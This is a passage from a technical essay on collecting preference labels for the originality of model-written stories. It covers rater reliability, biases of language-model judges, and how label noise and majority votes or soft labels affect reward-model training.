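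The readers' written reasons do show some common standards. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences. Experts more often discussed the narrator's voice, characters' inner lives and particular images. But in an interview after the study, one expert admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had passed over the more unusual text.

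A developer who wants less predictable writing should therefore be wary of asking lay readers which text is better, because they may mark down its unusual features. Experts are the better choice on this evidence, although nobody in the study rated originality directly. A developer making a storytelling app for the public has a good reason to use lay readers but will need more of them per pair of texts. Combining the two groups without recording who gave which label is harder to defend, especially because students and poets in the earlier study barely agreed about which poems were creative.

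### Asking the same people again

Researchers can separate taste from error by having the same people judge the same items again, since only taste is stable. With item value, taste and error measured as variances, two correlations are enough:

correlation between a rater's first and second scores = (item value + taste) / (item value + taste + error)

correlation between two raters = item value / (item value + taste + error)

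Correlations are not affected by how harsh or lenient each rater is overall. To estimate the share of variance due to taste, subtract the correlation between different raters' scores from the correlation between a rater's scores and their own earlier scores for the same work. Subtracting the correlation with their own earlier scores from 1 gives the share due to error. A person's agreement with their own earlier scores also limits, in practice, how well they can agree with anyone else.

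Psychologists have used this test widely on faces, art and voices. The table's correlations for gender and dominance come from *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, and those for attractiveness and abstract art come from *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas, using the midpoint where the source gives a range.

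| Judgement | Same rater, twice | Two different raters | Shared (%) | Taste (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of unfamiliar faces | 0.87 | 0.79 | 79 | 8 | 13 |
| Dominance of faces | 0.62 | 0.37 | 37 | 25 | 38 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| Liking of abstract art | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 | 20 | 51 | 29 |

Abstract art provides the best evidence for the taste view. Two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.20, but about half the variance in one person's ratings was stable and specific to that person. The panel's Cronbach's alpha was still 0.92. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports more mixed results. People's first and second ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average, so about half the variance was error. Individual taste accounted for 59 to 75 per cent of the stable variance, depending on the kind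 of singing or speech.

These were mostly ratings of liking, and people may have steadier opinions about what they like than about what is original. The few repeat tests of creativity ratings are less informative. In one, 61 people rated the creativity of 90 fashion outfits and rated them again two or four weeks later. The average score for each outfit was stable, with ICCs above .90, but some individuals' scores changed. The average of 60 people's ratings can reach a reliability of .90 even when a single person's reliability is only .13. *Stability of Assessment Using Creativity‐Related Indices* (2026) reports that creativity ratings of design products were stable over time with about 10 to 15 raters. Neither result shows how much of the disagreement between individuals was taste.

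In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers scored ideas on nine scales, including originality. They scored seven ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, but only one idea appeared in both. A researcher who gave that idea a lower score the second time could have changed their opinion of it or just been in a stricter mood. A stricter mood would cancel out in a preference pair. No repeat test of originality ratings for model-written stories seems to exist, so it remains unknown how much of the low agreement on those ratings reflects taste.

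Evidence from repeated ratings does not always favour taste. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. Their agreement was poor the first time, but their second scores correlated at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. Stable taste can't produce this pattern. Perhaps both annotators had come to interpret the scale similarly. Some convergence was likely in any case, because the researchers had chosen many of the texts for rescoring because the annotators' initial scores differed widely.

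A developer can run the test with choices instead of scores. Suppose six people each judge 100 pairs of stories and judge them again a month later. They repeat their own choice 80 per cent of the time, and two different people agree 65 per cent of the time. The formula linking agreement on choices to correlation between scores converts these rates to correlations of 0.81 for the same person and 0.45 for two different people, so about 36 per cent of the variance is taste and 19 per cent is error. If people repeated their own choice only 67 per cent of the time, the taste share would fall to about 6 per cent and the error share would rise to about 49 per cent. The sessions should be far enough apart that people forget their answers, because remembered answers would make error look like taste.

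### One score for every reader

Even if the test shows that the raters were careful and simply had different tastes, their labels could still be poor material for an ordinary reward model, which gives each response one score regardless of who is reading. Such a model fits stable differences in taste the same way it fits noise. If 60 per cent of readers always prefer story A and 40 per cent always prefer story B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher than B. The model learns the same gap if every reader prefers A but answers wrongly 40 per cent of the time, because the labels have the same proportions.

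*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) builds this view into its account of what a model can learn from preference data. It divides shared preference into what a program can check, what people can put into words, and what they struggle to express. Everything else goes into a single term labelled "noise & personal preference".

Taste can also do more harm than random error. If one person labels 5,000 pairs, their random errors largely cancel out during training, but the reward model will learn any consistent preference, such as a fondness for first-person narrators. Differences in taste cancel out only when the labels come from many people with different tastes, so developers should limit how many pairs each person labels.

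The difference between taste and error also determines what kind of extra ratings to buy. With the shares for abstract art, ten ratings of each item by one person would leave taste untouched and divide only the error by ten. The share of variance reflecting a common judgement would be

20 / (20 + 51 + 2.9) = 0.27

Ten ratings by ten different people would divide both:

20 / (20 + 5.1 + 2.9) = 0.71

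If nearly all the disagreement were error, the two purchases would be almost equally useful.

A developer who records who gave each label can also train separate reward models for different groups of readers. The random forests were a small-scale example, with one model per reader. Separate models can learn each group's stable tastes, although each has fewer labels to train on. With only one reward model, the developer has to decide whose majority counts as correct, and honest labels from everyone outside that majority will count as errors.

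## The view that model judges can supply the labels

Hiring several careful readers for every pair of stories soon becomes too expensive. Developers can instead use a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare texts in place of a person. If its scores closely follow the average opinion of a large panel, developers can get labels similar to the panel's without paying a panel to read every pair.

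### Cost, repeatability and tuning

Model judges are much cheaper and faster than people. A language model can apply the TTCW to a story in seconds, while a person takes half an hour and costs $20. In the study of incremental instructions, Singh and colleagues had language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, score all 1,920 stories, while their three volunteers scored 100.

A developer can also make a model judge repeatable by fixing its version, prompt and settings. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Chiang and Lee in which language models and experts rated the same items under the same instructions. The models' ratings tracked the experts' and stayed stable when the researchers changed the prompt's format or the sampling settings. More recent work is less reassuring, and *CLIN* cites evidence that model judgements of creativity shift with the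 prompt. Fixing the prompt gives repeatable scores, but another reasonable prompt might have given different ones.

The best argument for model judges is probably that they can be tuned on human ratings. A model trained on many people's ratings should learn mainly what the raters have in common, so it could predict a large panel's average better than any one of them could. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) describe two scorers trained on people's ratings of unusual uses for objects. OCSAI is a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 answers from nine datasets, and CLAUS is a smaller language model trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. In earlier studies, OCSAI's scores correlated with human ratings at up to .81.

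Researchers can tune a judge to individual experts instead. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) models how a language model's beliefs shift when it reads an expert's explanation, and uses the shift to predict that expert's judgements. This method suits a developer who wants to keep differences in taste, but it requires explanations from each expert.

### Checking a judge against a panel

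The usual check is to correlate the judge's scores with the average of several people's scores for the same texts. Random error on either side lowers the result, by an amount that the attenuation formula gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human average)

The true correlation between a model judge's ratings and the average human rating is the correlation that would remain if neither contained random error. Even a perfect judge can't be expected to correlate with the human average at more than the square root of that average's reliability.

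Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, used the language model Qwen3.6-27B to score unusual uses for everyday objects. Its ICCs with the average of two human raters ranged from 0.407 to 0.568 across originality, surprise and utility, compared with 0.677 to 0.790 between the people. For originality, the judge reached 84 per cent of the human figure, which fits 0.568 against 0.677. If 0.677 is the reliability of the two raters' average, and the judge is perfectly repeatable, the estimated true correlation is

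0.568 / √0.677 = 0.69

On the same assumption, one of the two raters would correlate with a very large panel at about 0.72, so the judge would be nearly as good as one trained person. If 0.677 instead describes a single rater, the estimates become 0.63 for the judge and 0.82 for one person. Both calculations treat an ICC as if it were a correlation. The raw figure of 0.568 understates the judge's performance, but the judge doesn't match a human rater under either reading.

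Hou and colleagues used a different method, the Alternative Annotator Test, to check the judge for their benchmark. With three experts, the researchers set one aside and ask whether the judge or that expert agrees more with the other two. They repeat this for each expert, and the judge passes if it wins more than half of the comparisons. The judge and the expert are compared against the same noisy answers, so unreliable raters don't count against the judge alone. The test also adds a margin in the judge's favor (0.2 when the annotators were experts), so the judge can win a comparison while agreeing somewhat less often than the expert.

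### Newer judges on the Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The first attempt to automate the TTCW failed. In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 the same 48 stories and fourteen questions as the experts. They prompted the models to list relevant elements of the story before answering, such as details that appeal to each of the five senses. Cohen's kappa between a model's answers and the experts' majority verdicts averaged 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. The highest kappa on any test was GPT-4's 0.31 for originality in thought. A judge could have agreed well with the experts by passing the *New Yorker* stories and failing the rest, so the models evidently failed to separate even those two groups.

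Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested newer models as judges of these stories. They ranked the machine-written stories for each plot by how many tests they passed according to the judge, and compared this with the experts' ranking. With the original prompts, the best of ten judges, Claude 3 Opus, had an average rank correlation of 0.25. They then had the judge compare each story with the *New Yorker* story of the same plot, on a five-point scale from significantly worse to significantly better, and ran each comparison twice, once in each order. With this method, Claude 3.5 reached a rank correlation of 0.49 and put 75 per cent of pairs in the experts' order, compared with 64 per cent for the best judges using the original prompts.

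This is progress, but there seem to have been only 36 pairs (three for each of 12 plots), so the improvement is four pairs. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts, apparently using the same stories. Differences between the three source models could also account for much of the accuracy. GPT-3.5's stories passed far fewer tests than the others. If the experts always ranked its story last, a judge that did the same and guessed between the other two would get 83 per cent of pairs right on average, without judging any story on its merits.

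The method also needs a good human story for every plot, which a developer usually won't have. Li and colleagues warn that the reference stories could favour particular styles and disadvantage unconventional writing. That would be a serious fault in a judge meant to reward originality.

Hou and colleagues report that another newer judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed the Alternative Annotator Test on all three TTCW originality tests. But passing may not be difficult when most of the correct answers are "no". On form, the experts failed stories 81 per cent of the time, and two experts agreed 82 per cent of the time. A judge that failed every story would therefore agree with an expert almost as often as another expert would. Its agreement would be 11 percentage points lower than another expert's on thought and 13 points lower on theme and content, both within the 20-point head start the test gives the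 judge. With so few stories per expert, it might still miss the test's requirement for statistical significance. Qwen2.5-72B may be much better than such a judge, but its pass is weak evidence that it is.

Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B both date from 2024, and current models may do better on these stories.

### Originality scores for whole stories

Singh and colleagues tested more recent judges. The judges' scores correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.437 for originality, 0.624 for craft and 0.633 for structure. The volunteers also agreed least about originality, which could lower that correlation even if the judges were no worse at rating it. Alpha for craft implies a reliability of 0.47 for the volunteers' average, so the estimated true correlation is 0.624 / √0.47, or about 0.9. For originality, the same calculation gives an impossible value above 1, so the volunteers' ratings are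 too noisy to show how well the judges rated it.

The average scores are more worrying. Over all 960 pairs, the judges rated stories written from piecemeal instructions 0.078 points higher for originality than stories written from the whole brief. On their 50 pairs, the volunteers rated the piecemeal stories 0.187 points lower, though they may have had no real preference. The two results still differ by 0.265 points, which is more than two and a half times the standard error of that difference. This isn't conclusive, because Singh and colleagues chose the 50 pairs to cover different models and genres rather than at random, and did not publish the judges' average for those 50 alone.

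A positive correlation and opposite preferences can both be real. The correlation covers 100 stories by six models, written for many different briefs. A judge could recognise that one model usually writes more original stories than another and still choose wrongly between two stories by the same model for the same brief. A developer's preference pairs require the second kind of judgement, and a good correlation across all the stories doesn't show that a judge can make it reliably.

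### Higher scores for machine-written ideas

Domanti and colleagues found a clearer disagreement between human and model ratings of short ideas. They collected 4,813 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork, all in Italian, of which 81 psychology students wrote 1,265 and ChatGPT-4o wrote 3,548. Two trained university students rated every idea for originality without knowing where it came from. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o then scored the same ideas, with ChatGPT-4o following the human raters' instructions.

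OCSAI's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 on the students' ideas but at only 0.28 over all the ideas. Part of this drop may have occurred because the human ratings had little variation for OCSAI to predict. The raters gave 94 per cent of the ideas a score of 2, and almost none of ChatGPT-4o's ideas scored higher.

All three automated scorers gave ChatGPT-4o's ideas higher average scores than the students' ideas, while the human raters scored the two almost equally. A narrow spread can't explain that difference. Domanti and colleagues suspected that the scorers were rewarding detail. In an example they take from earlier work, a language model suggests turning a shoe into a "Portable Zen Garden", then adds fine sand, tiny pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. They cut every answer down to its core idea, which in this example is "Portable Zen Garden", and ran the scorers again.

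| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o, full answer | Students, full answer | ChatGPT-4o, core idea | Students, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.04 | – | – |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

The students' figures in the table are midpoints between the published averages for the more creative and less creative halves of the group. With the detail removed, leaving only the core ideas, OCSAI still rated the machine higher, by about two-thirds of the original gap, CLAUS rated the two about equally, and ChatGPT-4o rated the students higher. Domanti and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which the more creative half outscored ChatGPT-4o on core ideas with all three scorers (only marginally with OCSAI). The midpoints are fairer because the paper sorted the students into halves separately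 for each scorer, using that scorer's own ratings, so the upper half was bound to score well.

Researchers often call this pattern self-preference, and *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* cites separate evidence that language models can recognise and prefer their own text. In these data, though, a preference for detail explains most of the effect. If the same language model wrote both responses in a preference pair, a general preference for its writing doesn't affect which one the judge chooses, but a judge that prefers detail still favours the more elaborate one. The developer could ask the judge to compare only the core ideas, which is easy with uses for a shoe but much harder with a story, where the originality may lie in how it is told.

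### Why repeating a judgement doesn't correct it

If a model judge has a stable bias, averaging its scores over repeated runs can make a wrong label more likely. Suppose a very large panel would rate story A 0.3 points more original than story B, but the judge adds 0.5 points to B because it is more detailed. The judge's scores also vary randomly from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the developer scores each story once, the judge puts B first 61 per cent of the time. If the developer averages 25 runs for each story, it puts B first 92 per cent of the time. Averaging removes most of the random error, which sometimes led the judge to put A first, but does not reduce the bias.

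Singh and colleagues report a case in which a model judge's more consistent judgements agreed less with people's. For each of 30 pairs of stories, the judge chose which story followed its brief better and which was better written. The researchers then reversed the order of the stories to see whether the judge's choices changed.

| Question | Same choice after reversing the order (%) | Agreement with a person (%) |
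|---|---|---|
| Which story follows the brief better? | 76.7 | 63.3 |
| Which story is better written? | 83.3 | 40.0 |

The 40 per cent agreement is close to chance, since raters could also call a tie and the weighted kappa was 0.078. But only one person judged each pair. If one person's reliability for overall quality is about 0.2, as it was for craft and structure, even a perfect judge would agree with that person on only about 65 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, ignoring ties. The low agreement could therefore reflect the people's errors as well as the judge's.

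Hou and colleagues suggest using a jury of several language models, so that no single model's bias decides the label. This works to the extent that the models' biases differ. In the study of shoes and forks, the three automated scorers correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.77, while OCSAI correlated with the human raters at only 0.28. All three gave higher scores to more elaborate answers, so a developer who took their agreement as proof of accuracy would have been misled.

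### Human biases and human checks

Supporters of model judges can reply that human panels have shared biases too. Reddit readers tended to vote for longer stories, and the 106 students who agreed so well as a group ranked the poems very differently from how the poets ranked them. People may also reward detail. Domanti and colleagues never had human raters score the core ideas without the detail, and they leave the question to future research.

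This reply is right that a panel's average is an imperfect measure of originality, but it does less to show that a model judge can reproduce the panel's labels. A bias peculiar to the judge raises the label error rate, whereas a bias the whole panel shares does not. Using one model judge for every pair is also like having one person label the whole dataset, because the judge's consistent preferences never cancel out.

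In mixed designs, a model judge does most of the scoring and people check a sample. Singh and colleagues, for example, had people score about 5 per cent of the stories. They advise researchers to check a judge's conclusions about each quality separately. Their results support this advice, since people and judges favoured the same condition on craft and structure but not on originality.

For training labels, the developer should check the model judge on randomly drawn pairs and have several people judge each pair. With 300 pairs, the measured agreement between the model and the human majority would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points, or about 18 with 30 pairs. Hou and colleagues tried several judges in a fixed order until one passed. This is a sensible way to find a judge, but it gives each quality several chances to pass by luck, so a developer who selects a judge this way should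 test it on new pairs.

People could also label the pairs on which the judge's choice changes when the order is reversed. These are probably the closest calls, and they would make up about 17 per cent of pairs at the rate Singh and colleagues found for writing quality. But a strong, stable bias leads the judge to the same choice in either order, so this step can't replace the random sample.

The random sample can also show what kind of mistake the judge makes. If the judge disagrees with the panel mainly when the less original story is longer or more detailed, the developer can match the stories for length or train the judge on the panel's choices. Subtracting the judge's average error would correct a comparison between two groups of stories, but it wouldn't show which individual labels were wrong.

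## How rater disagreement becomes wrong training labels

Studies of raters usually report a reliability coefficient, but a developer buying preference pairs needs to know how many labels will be wrong, meaning that they contradict the order a very large panel would give. The developer can calculate this number from the coefficient under a few simple assumptions.

### From reliability to the share of correct labels

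Suppose one rater scores a set of stories, and the scores have a variance of 1. Item value accounts for r of that variance, where r is the single-rater reliability, and taste and error account for the other 1 − r. Severity drops out because the same person scores both stories in a pair. If the developer draws two stories at random, the difference between their item values has a variance of 2r, and the difference between the rater's two scores has a variance of 2. The correlation between these two differences is

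2r / √(2r × 2) = √r

The rater's label is correct when both differences have the same sign. If item values and errors follow bell curves, two differences with a correlation of c have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c) / π, so

P(one rater's label is correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(√r) / π

Two raters' score differences have a correlation of r, which gives the agreement formula from the discussion of scores and choices:

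P(two raters agree) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Two raters agree with each other less often than either is correct, because each adds their own noise. The last two columns of the table come from putting the pooled reliability into the first formula.

| Single-rater reliability | Two raters agree (%) | One rater correct (%) | Average of three raters' scores correct (%) | Average of ten raters' scores correct (%) |
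|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 51 | 56 | 60 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 65 | 73 | 82 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 72 | 80 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 82 | 88 | 94 |

The lowest reliability is the alpha that Singh and colleagues published for originality ratings of model-written stories. At that level, one of their volunteers would be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip. This treats alpha as an ICC, an approximation that probably underestimates the volunteer's accuracy because alpha counts differences in raters' severity as disagreement. An alpha of 0.15, near the top of the plausible range, would give 63 per cent.

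A developer who knows only how often raters agree can run the second formula backwards. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a study of how to compare preference datasets, cites an earlier figure of 73 per cent agreement between annotators on the quality of responses to general instructions. That implies

r = sin(π × (0.73 − 0.50)) = 0.66

and one annotator would be correct about 80 per cent of the time. A simpler method assumes that every label has the same chance e of being wrong. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², and 73 per cent agreement gives an e of 0.16, or 84 per cent correct. The two answers differ because the bell-curve method allows for pairs that are nearly tied, on which even good annotators are often wrong.

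### What wrong labels do to the Bradley-Terry loss

The effect on training is easiest to follow if every label has the same chance of being wrong. If a share p of correct labels would favour story A, the share of actual labels that favour it is

e + (1 − 2e) × p

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches this share. If a pair's true reward gap is 2, p is 0.88. With an error rate of 35 per cent, which a reliability of 0.2 implies, the labels favour A only 61 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.47. A true gap of 6 shrinks to 0.62, the most any pair can reach at this error rate. The reward model can still learn which story is better, but it loses most of the information about how much better.

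The errors also slow learning. At the start of training all the rewards are about equal, so each pair pushes the model toward its label with the same strength. Out of 100 labels, 65 push in the right direction and 35 in the wrong one, for a net push of 30 instead of 100. With an error rate of e, the net push is 1 − 2e times what it would be with perfect labels.

With n labels, the signal in the total push grows in proportion to n(1 − 2e), while the random variation grows roughly as √n and isn't reduced by the factor 1 − 2e. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio as with error-free labels, the developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. For the four reliabilities in the table, that is about 68, 11, 5 and 2.5 times as many.

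*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derived the same factor more formally, for a loss that corrects for random errors. The factor describes how many pairs are enough to guarantee a trained model of a given quality, assuming a simplified kind of model and a known error rate. Real training could need more or fewer pairs, so the factors are better for comparing plans than for deciding exactly how many pairs to collect.

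Experiments with deliberately reversed labels can make the problem look smaller. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models were largely unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were reversed, across several datasets and model sizes. By the formula, a dataset with 30 per cent of its labels reversed is about as useful as a sixth of that dataset with its original labels. The result makes sense if a sixth of each dataset was enough to bring those models close to their best accuracy.

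That tolerance may not extend to originality ratings, because new errors combine with the ones already there. If two independent sources of error have rates e₁ and e₂, the remaining signal is (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Labels with a reliability of 0.2 are already wrong 35 per cent of the time. Reversing a random 30 per cent of them would leave a signal of 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, about the same as for labels with a reliability of 0.036.

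Large amounts of data can make up for a lot of noise, though. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions. The researchers found the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, although the fit was slightly looser, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. By the formula, the 300,000 labels were worth about 32,000 noiseless ones, which is still a large dataset.

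### Why errors cluster in close pairs

Real errors don't fall evenly on all pairs. If the item values of two stories are d standard deviations apart, one rater orders them correctly with probability

Φ(d × √(r / (2(1 − r))))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a reliability of 0.2, the rater is wrong 46 per cent of the time when the stories are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, 36 per cent when they are one apart, and 24 per cent when they are two apart. The rater is equally careful each time, but a small difference is easier for noise to overturn.

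In an example from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), annotators split 11 to 11 over one pair of summaries and were unanimous about another. Some simulations include this variation in agreement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated labels that were more likely to be correct when the two responses differed more in reward, and varied how steeply accuracy rose with that difference to produce overall error rates from 5 to 38 per cent.

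Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also argue that the error rate depends on the example. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 per cent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer, 6.1 per cent in UltraFeedback, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. These figures are hard to take literally as error rates. SHP would be almost useless if 48 per cent of its labels were wrong, and a high share could also mean that the model predicts that dataset badly.

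Labeling errors do less damage when two stories are almost equally original than when one is clearly more original. In the first case, if the reward model learns to score the slightly less original story higher, the mistake does little harm. The Bradley-Terry model also accounts for these errors, since it predicts nearly even votes when two rewards are nearly equal. The sample-size factors above are calculated as if errors were spread evenly over all pairs, so they could overstate the harm.

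It's less clear whether a developer should leave out close pairs. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons gave worse reward models and suggests that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends nearly the opposite, that annotators concentrate on pairs to which the current model gives similar rewards, but its labels came from a synthetic oracle rather than people. A close pair teaches the model a lot if its label is right, but people rating originality are most likely to mislabel close pairs. Seeking them out is therefore risky when labeling originality unless several people judge each pair.

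### One judgement per pair or three

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 judgements. They could buy one label for each of 30,000 pairs, or three for each of 10,000 pairs and take the majority vote. If each vote has the same independent chance e of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³

If raters make errors independently, taking the majority vote of three raters on each pair instead of using one rater lowers the error rate from 35 per cent to 28 per cent, but the same number of ratings then labels only a third as many pairs. To compare the two plans, multiply each plan's number of pairs by (1 − 2 × error rate)², which gives roughly the number of perfect labels it is equivalent to.

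| Single-rater reliability | One label wrong (%) | Majority of three wrong (%) | Value of 30,000 pairs labelled once (perfect labels) | Value of 10,000 pairs labelled three times (perfect labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 44 | 41 | 440 | 330 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 28 | 2,600 | 1,800 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 19 | 5,700 | 3,800 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 9 | 11,900 | 6,700 |

Labelling each pair once beats a three-rater majority vote in all four cases, and by a wider margin when the raters are reliable, because the second and third ratings then mostly repeat the first. When raters are unreliable, the extra ratings often don't improve the label. At an error rate of 35 per cent, all three raters agree on about 32 per cent of pairs, and they are right on 86 per cent of those. On the other 68 per cent they split two to one, and the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time, the same as a single rater, though those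 labels cost the developer three times as much.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) supports single labels when examples are cheap, annotations are expensive and worker quality is above a threshold. The first condition usually holds here, since a language model can write another pair of stories for very little. By the same arithmetic, three labels per pair are the better choice if preparing a pair costs more than about 0.6 times as much as one judgement at a reliability of 0.036, or 1.9 times as much at 0.7. Preparation could cost that much if paid writers wrote the stories. Three labels are also better if the developer has only 10,000 pairs and can't get more.

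A developer can get majority votes with fewer than three judgements per pair on average by skipping the third rater when the first two agree, since a third vote can't change the result. At an error rate of 35 per cent, this lowers the average to about 2.5 judgements. The budget then covers 12,200 pairs, equivalent to about 2,300 perfect labels, which is closer to the 2,600 from single labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a policy for pruning repeated labels that reduced annotation costs by 35 per cent while keeping more than 99.9 per cent of the original majority labels.

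Making each label nearly certain is much more expensive. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives an upper limit on the error of a majority vote among n people:

2 × exp(−n(1 − 2e)² / 2)

The developer would need about 85 votes per pair to guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent from raters who are each wrong 35 per cent of the time. This is a cautious limit, and about 29 votes would probably be enough if every pair were equally hard. The closest pairs would need many more.

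Repeated judgements are still useful for part of the data. A developer can't estimate reliability or recognise a careless rater if no two people judge the same pair. The developer also needs good labels for testing the reward model.

The budget can also pay for better raters. A single expert's ratings of short fiction had a reliability of about 0.55, and a single student's about 0.10. By the same measure, an expert's label is worth nearly seven student labels, so student labels are the better purchase only if seven of them cost less than one expert label. Students' opinions also differ from experts' in ways that don't average out, so the true ratio is higher.

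The best mix of high-quality and weak labels may also depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared high-quality labels at an assumed price of $1 each with weak ones at $0.10, on five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024, and a mixture could work best in between. A likely reason is that random mistakes average out as the budget grows but consistent ones remain. Those tasks had correct answers, however, so the dollar amounts don't carry over to originality.

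*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement in the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Each human annotation took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Judging two full stories would usually take longer. This result is a reason not to rely on the formula alone, because adding more labels only overcomes errors that are independent of one another.

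### Labels that record how strongly raters agreed

A soft label keeps the information that a majority vote throws away, by recording the share q of raters who chose story A. The loss becomes

loss = −q × log σ(gap) − (1 − q) × log(1 − σ(gap))

where gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This is equivalent to entering each vote as a separate pair. If the votes are independent and the reward model can represent the true preferences, three votes on each of 10,000 pairs then carry roughly as much information as single votes on 30,000 pairs. The developer still gives up variety, because the reward model sees a third as many stories.

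Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The table shows accuracy on two public tests, RewardBench and PPE-P, for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench (%) | PPE-P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7 | 59.3 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9 | 57.1 |
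| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4 | 60.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7 | 60.3 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons but worse in the fourth, where the difference was largest. Fang and colleagues also report that majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. The evidence for soft labels is therefore stronger for estimating how divided readers would be than for predicting which piece most of them would prefer.

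Raters can also give ordinal feedback, which means saying how much better one story is than another, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) shows that these answers can make learning easier in theory if they are right on average across raters. That assumption would fail if most raters shared a bias, such as a preference for longer stories.

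Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fitted a model that learns where one answer ends and the next begins. Each answer covers a range of reward gaps, and its probability is

σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. If the true gap is 1, a rater gives that answer with probability 0.62 − 0.38, or 0.24. This method learns the thresholds from the data, while earlier methods require the developer to choose numbers for each answer by hand.

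The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven-level preferences, which gave six cases. The best version of their method had the highest average on RewardBench in three cases and the highest total on a second test, RM-Bench, in four. Simpler ways of using the same answers scored highest in most of the others, so the method is reasonable to try but not a clear improvement.

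Afsharrad and colleagues also tested it by replacing some of the answers at random. Replacing 25 per cent left the RewardBench average about the same, and the model still learned something at 50 per cent. But a random choice among seven levels reverses the preference only about three times in seven, so these replacements reverse only about 11 and 21 per cent of the preferences. Both rates are well below the 35 per cent that a reliability of 0.2 implies.

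Soft labels and ordinal feedback have a shared weakness, which is that an ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by making the gap smaller. It can't distinguish two stories that everyone finds about equally original from a contested story paired with an ordinary one. Variance-aware models give each response both an average reward and a standard deviation, and predict

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

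Preference pairs alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every preference probability the same. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two anchor labels for each response, which record whether it passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a story passes the low one 84 per cent of the time and the high one 50 per cent, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If a second story passes them 69 and 50 per cent of the time, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so opinions of it vary more.

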